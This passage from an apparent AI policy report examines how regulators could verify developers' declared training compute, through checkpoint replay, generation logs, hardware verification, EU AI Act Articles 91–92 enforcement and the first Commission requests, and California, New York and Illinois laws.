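Disclosures by employees are unpredictable, and they are more likely to expose outright lies than doubtful readings of the rules. An employee who is told that the company's lawyers approved a narrow boundary may see nothing to report.

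### Logs and checkpoints

Erben and colleagues recommend that a provider's notification include the chips allocated to each phase of training, the expected utilisation and number format, the estimation method and its assumptions, the shortest and longest planned duration, and a timeline. Listing each phase separately makes it easier to notice when a provider may have left some training out of its count, for example if a reasoning model has no entry for reinforcement learning.

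An inspector could then test the records by repeating part of the run. The inspector would start from one checkpoint, perform the same updates on the same training data, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. An exact match is unlikely because chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so the inspector has to allow a small tolerance.

If the developer saved 1,000 checkpoints in pre-training, repeating the stretch between two consecutive checkpoints takes 7.9 × 10^21 operations, or about 5,500 H100-hours. At $2 an hour, this costs $11,000. If the developer had understated the token count evenly across the whole run, repeating any one stretch would reveal it.

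A careful developer would instead delete one continuous part of the log. Deleting 5 trillion tokens this way removes 208 of the 1,000 stretches and leaves one false join among the roughly 790 that remain. Checking 20 stretches at random costs $220,000 and has about a 1 in 40 chance of finding the join. The inspector would do better to first measure how far the parameters moved between consecutive checkpoints, which takes very little computation, and then rerun the stretches where they moved unusually far.

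The figure that covers only pre-training would pass this test, since the pre-training log is genuine. Two further comparisons can expose missing stages. If the first checkpoint doesn't contain fresh random values, the developer started from an earlier model. If the last checkpoint differs from the released model, the developer trained the model further after saving it.

Neither comparison detects computation that did not affect the model's parameters, such as generating samples or rollouts that the developer never trained on. In the example, synthetic text and rollouts together took 2 × 10^24 operations, more than enough to determine whether the model crosses the threshold. The inspector needs generation logs as well as training logs to count this computation, and a developer could delete the generation logs without changing any checkpoint.

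### Proving what a training run did

The weakness of all these records is that the developer chooses what to hand over. Researchers working on verifiable training are trying to remove that choice.

Erben and colleagues give the example of *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a system in which chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the model's weights as they run. The developer would keep enough information about each run to show an inspector how those weights were produced. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up an unmonitored stock. An inspector who found a snapshot that didn't belong to any declared run would know that the developer's declarations were incomplete. Erben and colleagues think such a system could be very effective, but they say that the technology isn't available yet and that the system would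 need cooperation between governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board sets out several routes that differ in how much they reveal and how soon they could work:

- **Confidential computing**, a feature of the latest chips, lets two parties run agreed code on private inputs and see only the result. The Board's example is testing a secret model on a secret set of questions. The same arrangement could calculate a compute total from a developer's private files, although it wouldn't prove that the files were complete.
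- **Added meters** could measure each chip's energy use and communication and detect tampering. They can't show what the chip was calculating. In the example they would reveal the other 10.1 million chip-hours, but not whether these went on rollouts or on customers.
- **New chip designs** could confirm any property of a computation, including the number of operations. The Board expects these to take a few years to develop and install widely.
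- **Neutral data centres**, which the parties build and guard together, would let them verify sensitive work without exposing it to one another.

Experts disagree on whether hardware verification between rival states can work. In the estimates the Board collected, optimists expect it to take tens of millions of dollars and two years to reach production at scale, while pessimists consider it impossible. These are opinions rather than test results, and they concern states that may try to break the system. A regulator has an easier task with a company in its jurisdiction, because it can demand documents and punish false answers.

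Better hardware also wouldn't settle which operations count toward the declared figure. A chip could certify that it performed 8 × 10^23 operations for rollouts, and the developer could still argue that the rule excludes those operations.

### The EU's enforcement powers

The European Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office usually starts with informal talks, which the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues and describes as its first tool of choice. If these aren't enough, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. According to Mondaq, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

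This power covers compute figures because they are part of the technical documentation that providers must keep. Providers of open-source models don't have to keep that documentation unless the model carries systemic risk. An open-source developer that wrongly puts its model's training compute below 10^25 FLOP may therefore have no compute record to hand over, though the Commission can still ask for additional information.

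If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. An evaluation measures what the model can do, so it can't establish how many operations the training took. But it may make the exact count unnecessary, because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than compute. Erben and colleagues see designation as the natural response to a provider that appears to have avoided notification. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce risks and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

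Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives two limits on fines, €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. According to Mondaq, the same limits apply to a provider that ignores a request, answers it misleadingly or obstructs an evaluation.

The Commission has to show that a breach was intentional or negligent. This would be straightforward for a false token count, but harder for a count that left work out by defining training compute narrowly, if the developer had written down a plausible reading of the guidelines at the time. The Commission can avoid this difficulty by asking the developer to itemise its count. The developer must then either reveal the omitted work or give a false answer, which is itself a breach.

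The AI Office has few people for detailed investigations. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the 2027 budget. A Pour Demain report, summarised in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. The office can also draw on the scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

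### The first requests

The AI Office almost certainly sent its first formal requests in the week of 24 August 2026, the date Mätzler gives. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time "this week". MLex quoted a Commission spokesman on the requests the same day, so Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late.

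On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies. Its spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One, about safety and security, went to developers including some of the most advanced. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic.

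None of these accounts mentions training compute. MLex says the Commission asked how companies train their models, which could include compute, but the other descriptions suggest that the question was about training data.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. He adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. If the office used developers' own classifications to decide who received those questions, a developer that understated its compute would have avoided them.

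### Audits and false statements in US state laws

The American laws give regulators fewer means of checking a declared figure, because they focus on safety practices and the accuracy of public statements. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of a frontier model. It also forbids large developers to mislead the public about how they follow their own safety frameworks. It exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. In New York the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

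California doesn't separately require developers to file an operation count, so an understated count may never appear in a document that the state could call false. A developer is more likely to violate the act by failing to publish a framework or report an incident after crossing 10^26 operations. To prove that violation, the attorney general would have to establish the count, and the developer could point out that the act doesn't specify whether to include the operations used to generate synthetic data.

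Illinois's yearly audit has a similar limit. An auditor with access to training records could also look at how the company counts operations, but only developers above the threshold must be audited. A company that has trained a model with 1.15 × 10^26 operations but counts 9.6 × 10^25 will not hire an auditor unless another of its models already brings it under the law.
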